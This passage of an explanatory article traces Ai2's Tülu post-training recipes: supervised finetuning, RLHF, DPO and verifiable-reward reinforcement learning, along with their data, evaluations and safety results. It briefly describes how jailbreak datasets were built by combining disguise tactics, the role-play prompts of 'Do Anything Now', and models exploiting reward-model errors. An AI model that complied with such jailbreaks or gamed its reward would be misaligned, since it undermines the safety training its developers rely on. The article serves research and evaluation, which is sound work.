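# Ai2's Tülu program: open recipes for post-training language models

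## 2022 to 2023: what post-training is, and the first two Tülu releases

Tülu is a series of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released between 2023 and 2025. Ai2 also published the training data, code and evaluations for each release. The series is named after a hybrid of two camel species.

The series is about post-training, the training after pretraining that makes a language model follow instructions, solve tasks and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining produces a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. A base model has absorbed a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training turns it into something like ChatGPT. The large AI companies keep most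 of this work private. Ai2 set out to do it in public, so that anyone could rerun the procedure, change one part and measure the difference.

### InstructGPT's three steps

The first two Tülu releases derive from a procedure that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In that paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

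The first was supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses to prompts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the responses. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers.

For the second step the contractors stopped writing and started ranking. They saw between four and nine model responses to the same prompt and put them in order, over some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs with one better response (chosen) and one worse (rejected), and data of this kind goes by the name of preference data. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The loss for one pair, with $y_w$ chosen and $y_l$ rejected, is

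$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores matters. A difference of 0 predicts a coin flip between the responses, and a difference of 2 predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time.

The third step was reinforcement learning, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although people often use that name for the whole pipeline. Its objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

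$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the average reward for the responses $y$ that the model in training generates for the prompts $x$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

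Without the penalty, the model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the second Tülu paper, later wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which uses the term "over-optimization" for when a model learns too much from its reward and gets worse at everything else. A high β protects against this, but the model then learns little.

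For the third step, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update, in addition to the KL penalty on total distance from the SFT model. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced the response. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping this ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that an update gains nothing by pushing the ratio further. PPO also needs a value function, another network that estimates how much reward to expect. Together with the reward model, the reference model and the model being trained, that makes four networks to run at once, which partly explains why few outsiders tried it.

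Contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. But RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax." They reversed most of the drop by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the PPO updates. They also warn that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of particular people, mostly their contractors and researchers. Those contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

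### What outsiders could not see

After InstructGPT, companies disclosed less about how they trained their models. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4 had gone through RLHF but, citing competition and safety, declined to describe the model's size, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Late in 2023, *RLHF progress*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, said that people at OpenAI and Anthropic worked more by trial and error than from clear recipes, and generally did not share the few things they did understand.

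Outsiders did have base models. Meta's LLaMA had open weights, meaning researchers could download the trained network, and in the first half of 2023 they finetuned it on whatever instruction data they could find. Some claimed that the resulting chatbots matched ChatGPT, mostly based on a handful of tasks with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Tülu 1: twelve datasets, one base model

Ai2's first contribution was *How Far Can Camels Go?* (June 2023), in which Wang, Ivison and colleagues finetuned LLaMA on each of 12 public instruction datasets and ran the same tests on every resulting model. They used only SFT, since open resources for reinforcement learning were still rare. They released the models, the data, and Open Instruct, their training and evaluation code.

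The datasets differed a lot in origin and response length. Flan V2 and SuperNI repackage older academic language tasks as instructions. Databricks employees wrote Dolly from scratch. Alpaca and related datasets contain text from OpenAI's models, and ShareGPT consists of conversations that users had with chatbots and then posted online. The average ShareGPT response is 358 tokens long, compared with 31 for Flan V2.

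To make them comparable, the team put everything into one chat format, with markers for where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. They then computed the loss only on the assistant's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{j\,:\,t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the conversation and $Y$ is the set of tokens in the assistant's responses. The model reads the user's messages as context, but training never rewards it for imitating them.

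The table gives the 2023 scores for some of the LLaMA models with 13 billion parameters (13B), with one column for each set of training data. MMLU tests factual knowledge, GSM tests grade-school maths, and BBH (Big-Bench Hard) tests mixed reasoning tasks. TydiQA has questions in 11 languages, each about a passage that contains the answer. Codex-Eval counts the programming problems that a model solves in at least one of ten attempts. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's response to an open-ended request with one from OpenAI's older Davinci-003, and the score is how often it picks the model's.

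| Test | None (base model) | SuperNI | Chain-of-thought | Flan V2 | GPT4-Alpaca | ShareGPT | Human mixture | Human + GPT mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.7 | 44.2 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| GSM | 14.5 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| BBH | 39.3 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 43.3 |
| TydiQA | 43.2 | 50.2 | 47.8 | 47.2 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 47.0 | 45.6 |
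| Codex-Eval | 28.6 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 16.8 | 36.6 | 34.1 | 25.0 | 35.9 |
| AlpacaEval | – | 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 35.0 | 56.5 |
| Average | – | 20.9 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 37.6 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 45.2 |

No single dataset gave the best results on every test. Chain-of-thought data, whose example responses spell out intermediate reasoning, raised the maths score from 14.5 to 40.0 but barely helped with open-ended requests. Training on ShareGPT gave the highest AlpacaEval score, 70.5, but lowered the TydiQA score by nearly 13 points. Training on SuperNI, which has very short answers, sharply reduced the score on a reasoning test, from the base model's 39.3 to 4.5.

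The obvious response was to combine datasets. One mixture held only human-written data, and the other added GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. The second had the best average score, 45.2, and the models Ai2 trained on it at four sizes became Tülu.

That result is less certain than it looks, though. The team used only 200 GSM questions, so the mixture's lead over pure chain-of-thought data is a single question. At 65B, the mixture averaged 56.7 and ShareGPT alone averaged 56.3, and that lead comes entirely from TydiQA, where the model trained on ShareGPT had lost 25 points. A broader average in the paper's appendix, which adds a second version of most tests, puts ShareGPT ahead at 65B, by 48.1 to 47.0. It is safer to conclude that a mixture avoids the worst losses, which is still a good reason to use one.

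The choice of base model mattered more than most choices of data. Finetuned on the same mixture at about 7B parameters, OPT averaged 22.2, Pythia 26.2, LLaMA 38.3 and Llama 2 (added in a later version of the paper) 45.7. The order roughly follows how much text each was pretrained on, with under 0.3 trillion tokens for OPT and Pythia, 1 trillion for LLaMA and 2 trillion for Llama 2. The 7B Llama 2 scored slightly higher than the 13B LLaMA. Finetuning also helped large models less. At 65B it raised the MMLU score by half a point and lowered the BBH score by 3.7. The best Tülu model still scored far below ChatGPT, which averaged 72.3 on these tests, and GPT-4, which averaged 86.9.

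### Why GPT-4's verdicts were suspect

AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, gave the 13B ShareGPT model a higher win rate (70.5) than the 65B Tülu (61.8), even though Tülu was five times larger and scored higher on all five other tests. Wang and colleagues therefore plotted each 13B model's win rate against the average number of unique tokens in its responses and found a correlation of 0.96.

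They then tried a dummy judge that ignores content and picks the response with more unique tokens. Its win rates were higher than GPT-4's overall, but the two rose together, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variance. This does not prove that GPT-4 was counting words, since longer and more varied responses are often more helpful, and a model trained to give three-word answers should lose. Win rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

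So the team had eighteen annotators, all Ai2 researchers or University of Washington students, compare responses to 332 instructions without knowing which model had written which. They judged whether each response was acceptable and which one in each pair was more helpful. Two annotators checked a subset of 119 examples and agreed at a rate of 0.84 on acceptability and 0.72 on the comparison (with half credit where one of them called a tie).

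The human annotators agreed with GPT-4 that ChatGPT beat the 65B Tülu, which in turn beat the 7B Tülu. They also clearly favoured the 65B Tülu over a 65B model trained only on the human-written mixture. But GPT-4 had ranked the 7B Tülu above that 65B human-mixture model, by 48.6 to 43.4, while the annotators found the larger model's responses acceptable more often. This is only one comparison, and it is indirect because no annotator saw those two models side by side, but it fits the suspicion that GPT-4 was rewarding a fuller style over a sounder answer.

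### Safety as a side effect

The first recipe included no dedicated safety training, and Ai2 did not try to filter offensive material out of the data. The training still reduced toxic output on ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups. The base LLaMA 13B produced toxic output 82.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the 13B Tülu and 27.7% for ChatGPT. The human-written mixture lowered the rate only to 76.9%, so most of the reduction came with the text from OpenAI's models.

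Wang and colleagues suspected that their models had overfitted on refusals and would turn down anything mildly unpleasant, but they did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. The effect of the borrowed refusals also depended heavily on the base model. With Llama 2 trained on the same mixture, toxic output was still 18.7% for the 13B model and 39.9% for the 7B.

### Tülu 2: less data, then preferences

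Five months later the team rebuilt the recipe on Llama 2, at 7B, 13B and 70B. *Camels in a changing climate* (Ivison, 2023) states that their aim was an open-source equivalent of ChatGPT.

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) cut the SFT mixture by a third, from 490,445 examples to 326,154. They reduced Flan and chain-of-thought data to 50,000 examples each, dropped Dolly and kept only the best-rated threads of Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations. They added about 60,000 examples from two newer GPT-written sets, some scientific reading tasks and 140 hand-written examples to train the model to give its own name. ShareGPT was now the largest part, with 114,046 examples, though Ai2 removed it from the next recipe. The researchers also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, which cut the number of truncated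 examples from 63,900 to 20.

On average, the new models beat Llama 2 models trained on the old mixture by 6.4 points at 7B, 4.8 at 13B and 0.9 at 70B. Scores on maths and TydiQA fell at every size, and the drop in maths was probably due to the cut in chain-of-thought examples. The old-mixture scores at 7B and 13B match those of the earlier Tülu 1.1 models, which had the shorter length limit, so some of the gain may come from longer examples rather than better ones. Toxic output at 7B fell from 39.9% to 7.0%.

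The bigger change was a second stage of training on preferences. The team chose direct preference optimization (DPO) over PPO for this stage. Rafailov and colleagues had published DPO that May.

DPO starts from the same RLHF objective, reward minus β times KL. Mathematicians had long known its exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

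In words: take the reference model and scale each response's probability up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

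$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses how much more likely a response has become, relative to the reference model, as the reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The term inside σ is then about 0.46, which gives a 61% predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred, up from 50% at the start. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

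Each DPO training step computes the probabilities of both responses under the frozen reference model and the model in training, then updates the model in training. The model doesn't have to generate text during training, and DPO uses two networks where PPO uses four. However, the model learns only about responses someone has already collected. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that these come from the reference model itself, but they expected people to reuse public datasets, as people later did.

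The dataset was UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built without human annotators. They collected responses to each of 63,967 prompts from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To turn the scores into pairs, Ai2 followed Hugging Face's recipe from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which marked the response with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. The Hugging Face team had trained a 7B model for three epochs with β at 0.1. Ai2 found that these settings also worked for a model ten times as large, with a very low learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The 70B run took about seven days on 512 TPU cores and was the first stable use of DPO at that scale.

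### Did DPO leave capabilities intact?

The summary of findings in *Camels in a Changing Climate* states that DPO greatly improved open-ended responses "without degrading model capabilities". These are the paper's own scores from 2023, before and after DPO:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
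| BBH | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Codex-Eval | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Average | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

The claim roughly holds for English. The models' average score on MMLU, GSM, BBH and Codex-Eval rose by 0.2 points at 7B and 0.8 at 13B, and fell by about 0.75 points at 70B. These changes are small for tests of this size.

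The claim is false for other languages. DPO cut the 70B model's TydiQA score by a third, which lowered its overall average by 1.7 points despite the gain on AlpacaEval, and the drop grew with model size. SFT had already lowered the score from the base Llama 2 70B's 62.6, and the two stages together removed almost 27 points. The body of the paper reports the drop and claims only that DPO does not "dramatically harm" most other metrics, wording the summary should have kept.

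Ivison and colleagues attribute the loss to the data, which is mostly English at both stages, and suggest mixing in other languages. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Longer answers may also have contributed. TydiQA scores the overlap between the model's answer and a short reference answer, so a longer answer loses points even when it is correct, and DPO made the 70B model's AlpacaEval responses 40% longer. The Tülu 1 results fit this explanation, since training on SuperNI's short answers gave the best TydiQA score and training on GPT4-Alpaca's long ones gave the worst. If this is right, some of the 17.8-point drop reflects longer answers rather than a loss of ability in other languages.

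The rise on AlpacaEval deserves at least as much suspicion. GPT-4 produced the scores behind the training pairs and also judged the test, so the model was in effect trained on its judge's preferences. The 70B model scored 95.1, above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (91.2), though that version beat it by more than 13 points on MMLU and 23 on GSM. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the gains were modest at 13B and 70B, and there was no gain at 7B. Ai2 left out the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for every model trained on UltraFeedback, because that dataset includes TruthfulQA prompts.

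Before DPO, Tülu 2 70B scored between two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. It averaged 73.8, against 72.3 for the March version and 77.6 for the June version, but was well behind both in programming.

Ai2 had picked DPO for its simplicity, without comparing it with PPO. In June 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on Tülu 2 13B. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, but the choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The paper included no multilingual tests, so the TydiQA drop remained unexplained.

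## November 2024: Tülu 3's data, preference tuning and safety results

In November 2024 Ai2 released Tülu 3, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8B and 70B parameters. A 405B version followed in January 2025. Ai2 first chose the skills it wanted the models to have (knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety), then collected or generated data for each. Training ran in three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and rewards only the correct ones.

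### The SFT mixture

The new mixture had 939,344 prompts, almost three times as many as Tülu 2's. More than a third were maths problems.

| Skill | Prompts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 334,252 | Persona-driven problems, NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Coding | 142,275 | Evol CodeAlpaca, persona-driven Python tasks |
| General chat | 116,872 | WildChat, No Robots, Open Assistant |
| Safety and noncompliance | 110,983 | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
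| Knowledge | 104,982 | Flan V2, scientific texts, tables |
| Other languages | 100,000 | Aya |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | Persona-driven instructions |

About 285,000 of these prompts, or 30%, were persona-driven. A language model asked to invent thousands of maths problems soon starts repeating itself, so Ai2 added a short description of a person, taken from a large public collection, to each request. Asking for a problem that a beekeeper might meet gives a different result from asking for one that a tax accountant might meet. GPT-4o wrote the maths problems and their solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python solutions. The prompts for precise instruction following contained constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

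Ai2 also checked the licence and origin of each public dataset, and as a result excluded ShareGPT, the largest part of the Tülu 2 mixture. It replaced much of it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot.

Tülu 2's training made the model worse in languages other than English. The 100,000 Aya examples could have reversed this, but Ai2's main tests for Tülu 3 didn't include a multilingual one, so its scores don't show whether they did.

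Anyone can download the mixture from Ai2's *tulu 3 datasets*, and other researchers have since tried to improve on it. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) combined it with SmolTalk, an SFT dataset from Hugging Face, and kept the examples that rated best for quality and task coverage. The resulting dataset, TuluTalk, is 14% smaller than Ai2's mixture. A Llama model averaged 51.62 when finetuned on TuluTalk, 50.32 on the Tülu 3 mixture, and 51.38 on SmolTalk alone. Because SmolTalk alone scored nearly as high as TuluTalk, much of the gain over Ai2's mixture may come from SmolTalk's examples rather than the selection.

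### Keeping test questions out of the training data

Public datasets often contain questions from the tests used to evaluate models, and a model trained on them can score well by memory. Ai2 looked for 8-grams, runs of eight consecutive tokens, that appeared in both a test question and a training example. If matching 8-grams covered more than half of a question's tokens, Ai2 counted the question as overlapping with that example. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test, Ai2 dropped the dataset or removed the matching examples. Evol CodeAlpaca, for instance, contained many problems from the programming test HumanEval, so Ai2 released a cleaned version.

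The method takes little compute and is still common. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer Ai2 tool that also matches n-grams. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another open family of models, describes an 8-gram search that gives more weight to rarer phrases.

But n-gram matching can't catch reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for these semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, Ai2's later model. Every training set it examined contained duplicates of problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems. The researchers reran published decontamination procedures, including Olmo 3's own, and found that they removed few of the duplicates. The study did not examine Tülu 3, but Tülu 3's 8-gram filter would also miss reworded test questions, and its hundreds of thousands of synthetic maths and coding problems could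 easily include some.

### Development tests and unseen tests

Even with clean data, a team can overfit to its tests by choosing whichever mixture or setting scores best on them. Ai2 therefore used one set of tests to make development decisions and did not look at scores on a second, unseen set until the models were finished. Most unseen tests had a counterpart in the development set. MMLU-Pro and GPQA tested knowledge, as MMLU did, and BigCodeBench tested programming, as HumanEval did. The unseen tests also used plainer prompts, without worked examples, to resemble ordinary use.

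The design choices generalized to the unseen tests for most skills. Instruction following was the clear exception, with far lower scores on IFEval-OOD, which uses constraints that do not appear in the development test, IFEval. The IFEval scores alone looked excellent, so this gap is good evidence that unseen tests are useful. Ai2 had no unseen test for safety.

### Building the preference data

Tülu 2 had used UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts. For Tülu 3, Ai2 rebuilt the UltraFeedback procedure at a larger scale:

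1. The team chose prompts. Some came from the SFT mixture, some from the same sources but unused in SFT, and some from elsewhere, including UltraFeedback itself.
2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of open and closed models of various sizes, and each wrote a response.
3. GPT-4o rated the responses on UltraFeedback's four aspects, and Ai2 paired the best-rated one with a random lower-rated one, as it had for Tülu 2.
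4. For part of the data, one of the competing responses came from the Tülu 3 SFT model itself. These are the on-policy responses.

The last step matters because pairs written entirely by other models may include few of the mistakes that the model in training makes. In his launch post, *Tülu 3*, Lambert reports gains from on-policy data and notes that closed labs rely on it heavily, partly because OpenAI's terms of service bar them from training on GPT-4's output.

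Adding more unique prompts also helped, but adding more responses to the same prompts did not. Prompts the model had not seen in SFT were slightly more useful than reused ones, and combining both worked best. The final datasets had about 271,000 pairs for the 8B model and more than 300,000 for the 70B.

### Length-normalised DPO

Ordinary DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all the tokens of a response. A long response can therefore build up a large total through many tiny changes, and AI judges tend to favour long responses anyway. Length-normalised DPO divides each total by the number of tokens in the response, written $|y|$:

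$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and its log-ratio (the logarithm of its new probability over its old one) is +10, while the rejected response has 200 tokens and a log-ratio of −10. With β at 5, the value Ai2 used, the chosen response contributes 5 × 10/100 = 0.5 and the rejected one 5 × (−10)/200 = −0.25. The margin is 0.75, which gives a predicted probability of about 0.68 that the chosen response is preferred. Ordinary DPO would weight the two changes equally, but here the change in the shorter response counts twice as much because it is spread over half as many tokens. β has to be much larger than the 0.1 used in Tülu 2 because dividing by length makes the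 log-ratios much smaller.

Ai2 compared the algorithms starting from an SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7 on the development tests. Only length-normalised DPO improved on that average, with its best run reaching 57.3. Ordinary DPO lowered the average to 55.2, and the best PPO run reached 55.5. PPO also used fourteen times as much machine time as DPO, since a run took about 28 hours on two machines rather than about 4 hours on one.

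PPO scored slightly higher than ordinary DPO, as it had in Ai2's June 2024 comparison on Tülu 2, but a lead of 0.3 points did not justify using fourteen times as much compute. Length normalisation improved DPO by more than that with no extra compute. The figures are the best of several settings, chosen on the development tests, so the 1.8-point gap between length-normalised DPO and PPO is probably somewhat overstated.

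DPO on the finished preference data raised the 8B model's average score by four points. The scores below are from late 2024 and come from Ai2's model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT*, which covers the whole family. The last column shows Meta's post-trained version of the same base model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR (final) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
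| BBH | 67.9 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |

Tülu 3's average score was 2.6 points higher than that of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct at both 8B and 70B. The lead is uneven across tests, especially at 70B, where safety and AlpacaEval 2 (a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length) account for nearly all of it. On the other ten tests, Tülu 3 70B averages 77.4 and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 77.1. Matching Meta on most skills at 70B with a public recipe was still a considerable achievement in 2024.

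### Safety data

Unlike Tülu 1, whose safety behaviour was a side effect of text from OpenAI's models, Tülu 3 had three datasets for the purpose.

CoCoNot (10,983 prompts) covers requests that a model should not simply carry out. Many are harmless, such as questions with a false premise or tasks beyond the model's abilities.

WildJailbreak (50,000 prompts) contains direct harmful requests and jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. It also has harmless prompts in the same styles, so that a model doesn't learn to refuse every prompt that looks like an attack.

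WildGuardMix supplied another 50,000. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built it from 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories. They made the jailbreaks by using GPT-4 to extract tactics from real chatbot conversations, then combining two to seven tactics at random to disguise each plain request. They also included harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, because refusing to explain something like how to "kill" a Python process does not make a model safer.

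Removing all the safety data from SFT lowered the 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 but barely changed its scores for other skills, so safety training at this stage hardly reduced the model's other capabilities.

### The decline after SFT

The safety gain did not fully survive the later stages. Ai2 published these averages for all three sizes:

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR (final) | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
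|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

The score on one test fell much more than the average. This test uses "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character that has no rules. The 8B model resisted 88.3% of them after SFT, 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR. This drop accounts for more than half of the fall in the six-test average.

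On one of the six tests, XSTest, the 8B model's score rose over the same stages. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and it penalises needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. Part of the change may therefore be a general shift towards answering, which is welcome when the request is harmless but doesn't justify the result on "Do Anything Now". Since XSTest rose, the six-test average implies that the other four tests fell by about five points on average, though unevenly. The final 8B model was easier to jailbreak than the SFT model, though its average score was still about ten points above that of Meta's version.

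Ai2 did not establish the cause, but the ratings are one plausible reason. GPT-4o scored responses on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. None of these directly measures whether a response is harmful, and a response that complies with a jailbreak could score well on instruction-following. RLVR then rewarded correct maths and satisfied constraints, but not proper refusals.

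The mix of models used to generate preference pairs may also affect safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on six models of 7B to 8B parameters, using 10,000 safety-related prompts and varying the source of the responses. They counted how many of 100 harmful requests got a fully harmful answer. Models were safest when trained on pairs of their own responses, with a reward model picking the better one. They were least safe when the chosen response came from a stronger model and the rejected one was their own. Using responses from a pool of several models gave results in between. General test scores hardly differed, so they would not have revealed the safety problem.

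When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise surface style rather than safe behaviour. This explanation could apply to Tülu 3, whose preference data also came from a pool of models, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. It can't explain the further drop during RLVR, which used no preference pairs.

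Two of the six safety tests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, come from the same sources as Tülu 3's safety training data, which makes them easier than unfamiliar attacks. The judge on these tests is WildGuard, a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, so the model and its judge learned partly from the same examples. On a set of responses to XSTest prompts, WildGuard detected refusals with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 92.8, compared with 98.1 for GPT-4. Without an unseen safety test, we can't tell how far the average scores would carry over to new attacks.

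Ai2 describes the models as having "limited safety training" and warns that, unlike ChatGPT, they come without a filter on their responses. In a separate experiment, adding the WildGuard filter to a chat system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

### How open is a recipe that needs GPT-4o?

Ai2 calls Tülu 3's data, code and recipes fully open-source, and anyone can download the datasets and rerun the training. But Ai2 relied heavily on closed models to make those datasets. GPT-4o wrote most of the persona-driven data and judged the preference pairs, and Claude wrote Python solutions. Others can reuse the data but can't regenerate it exactly once OpenAI and Anthropic retire those versions of their models, and a company that wants to copy the procedure has to consider their terms of service. The base model, Llama 3.1, has open weights, but Meta licenses it on its own terms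 and has not disclosed what text it used for pretraining.

When Ai2 replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the resulting model averaged 57.2 instead of 57.3, so an open-weights judge would have done just as well. This comparison doesn't cover the synthetic SFT data or the base model.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) kept Tülu 3's 8B SFT model and preference prompts but removed every large model from the preference data pipeline. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones. They used no judge because they assumed that the larger model usually writes the better response. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 standard tests. Their method saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings and used 94% less computation to generate responses.

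This seems odd at first, since neither small model was stronger than the one in training. The explanation is that DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and the difference can point in a useful direction even when both are mediocre. Geng and colleagues showed this with a toy task. They took a 3B Llama model that used 5.9 bold section headings per response on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data. (That is also a fair warning about what DPO can do with a superficial difference.)

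The preference stage can therefore work without closed models. However, the experiment still started from Tülu 3's SFT model, whose training data included responses from GPT-4o and Claude.

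## 2024 to 2026: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and later tests of it

RLVR, the last stage of Tülu 3, replaces the reward model with short programs that check responses. A reward model estimates what people would prefer, but some tasks don't need that estimate. For example, a program can check whether a maths answer matches the known one, or whether a response has at least 300 words.

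### How RLVR works

The objective is the same as in RLHF, except that a checking function $v$ takes the place of the reward model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reference model is now the DPO model that RLVR starts from. Ai2 picked the value 10 in pilot experiments and did not tune it further.

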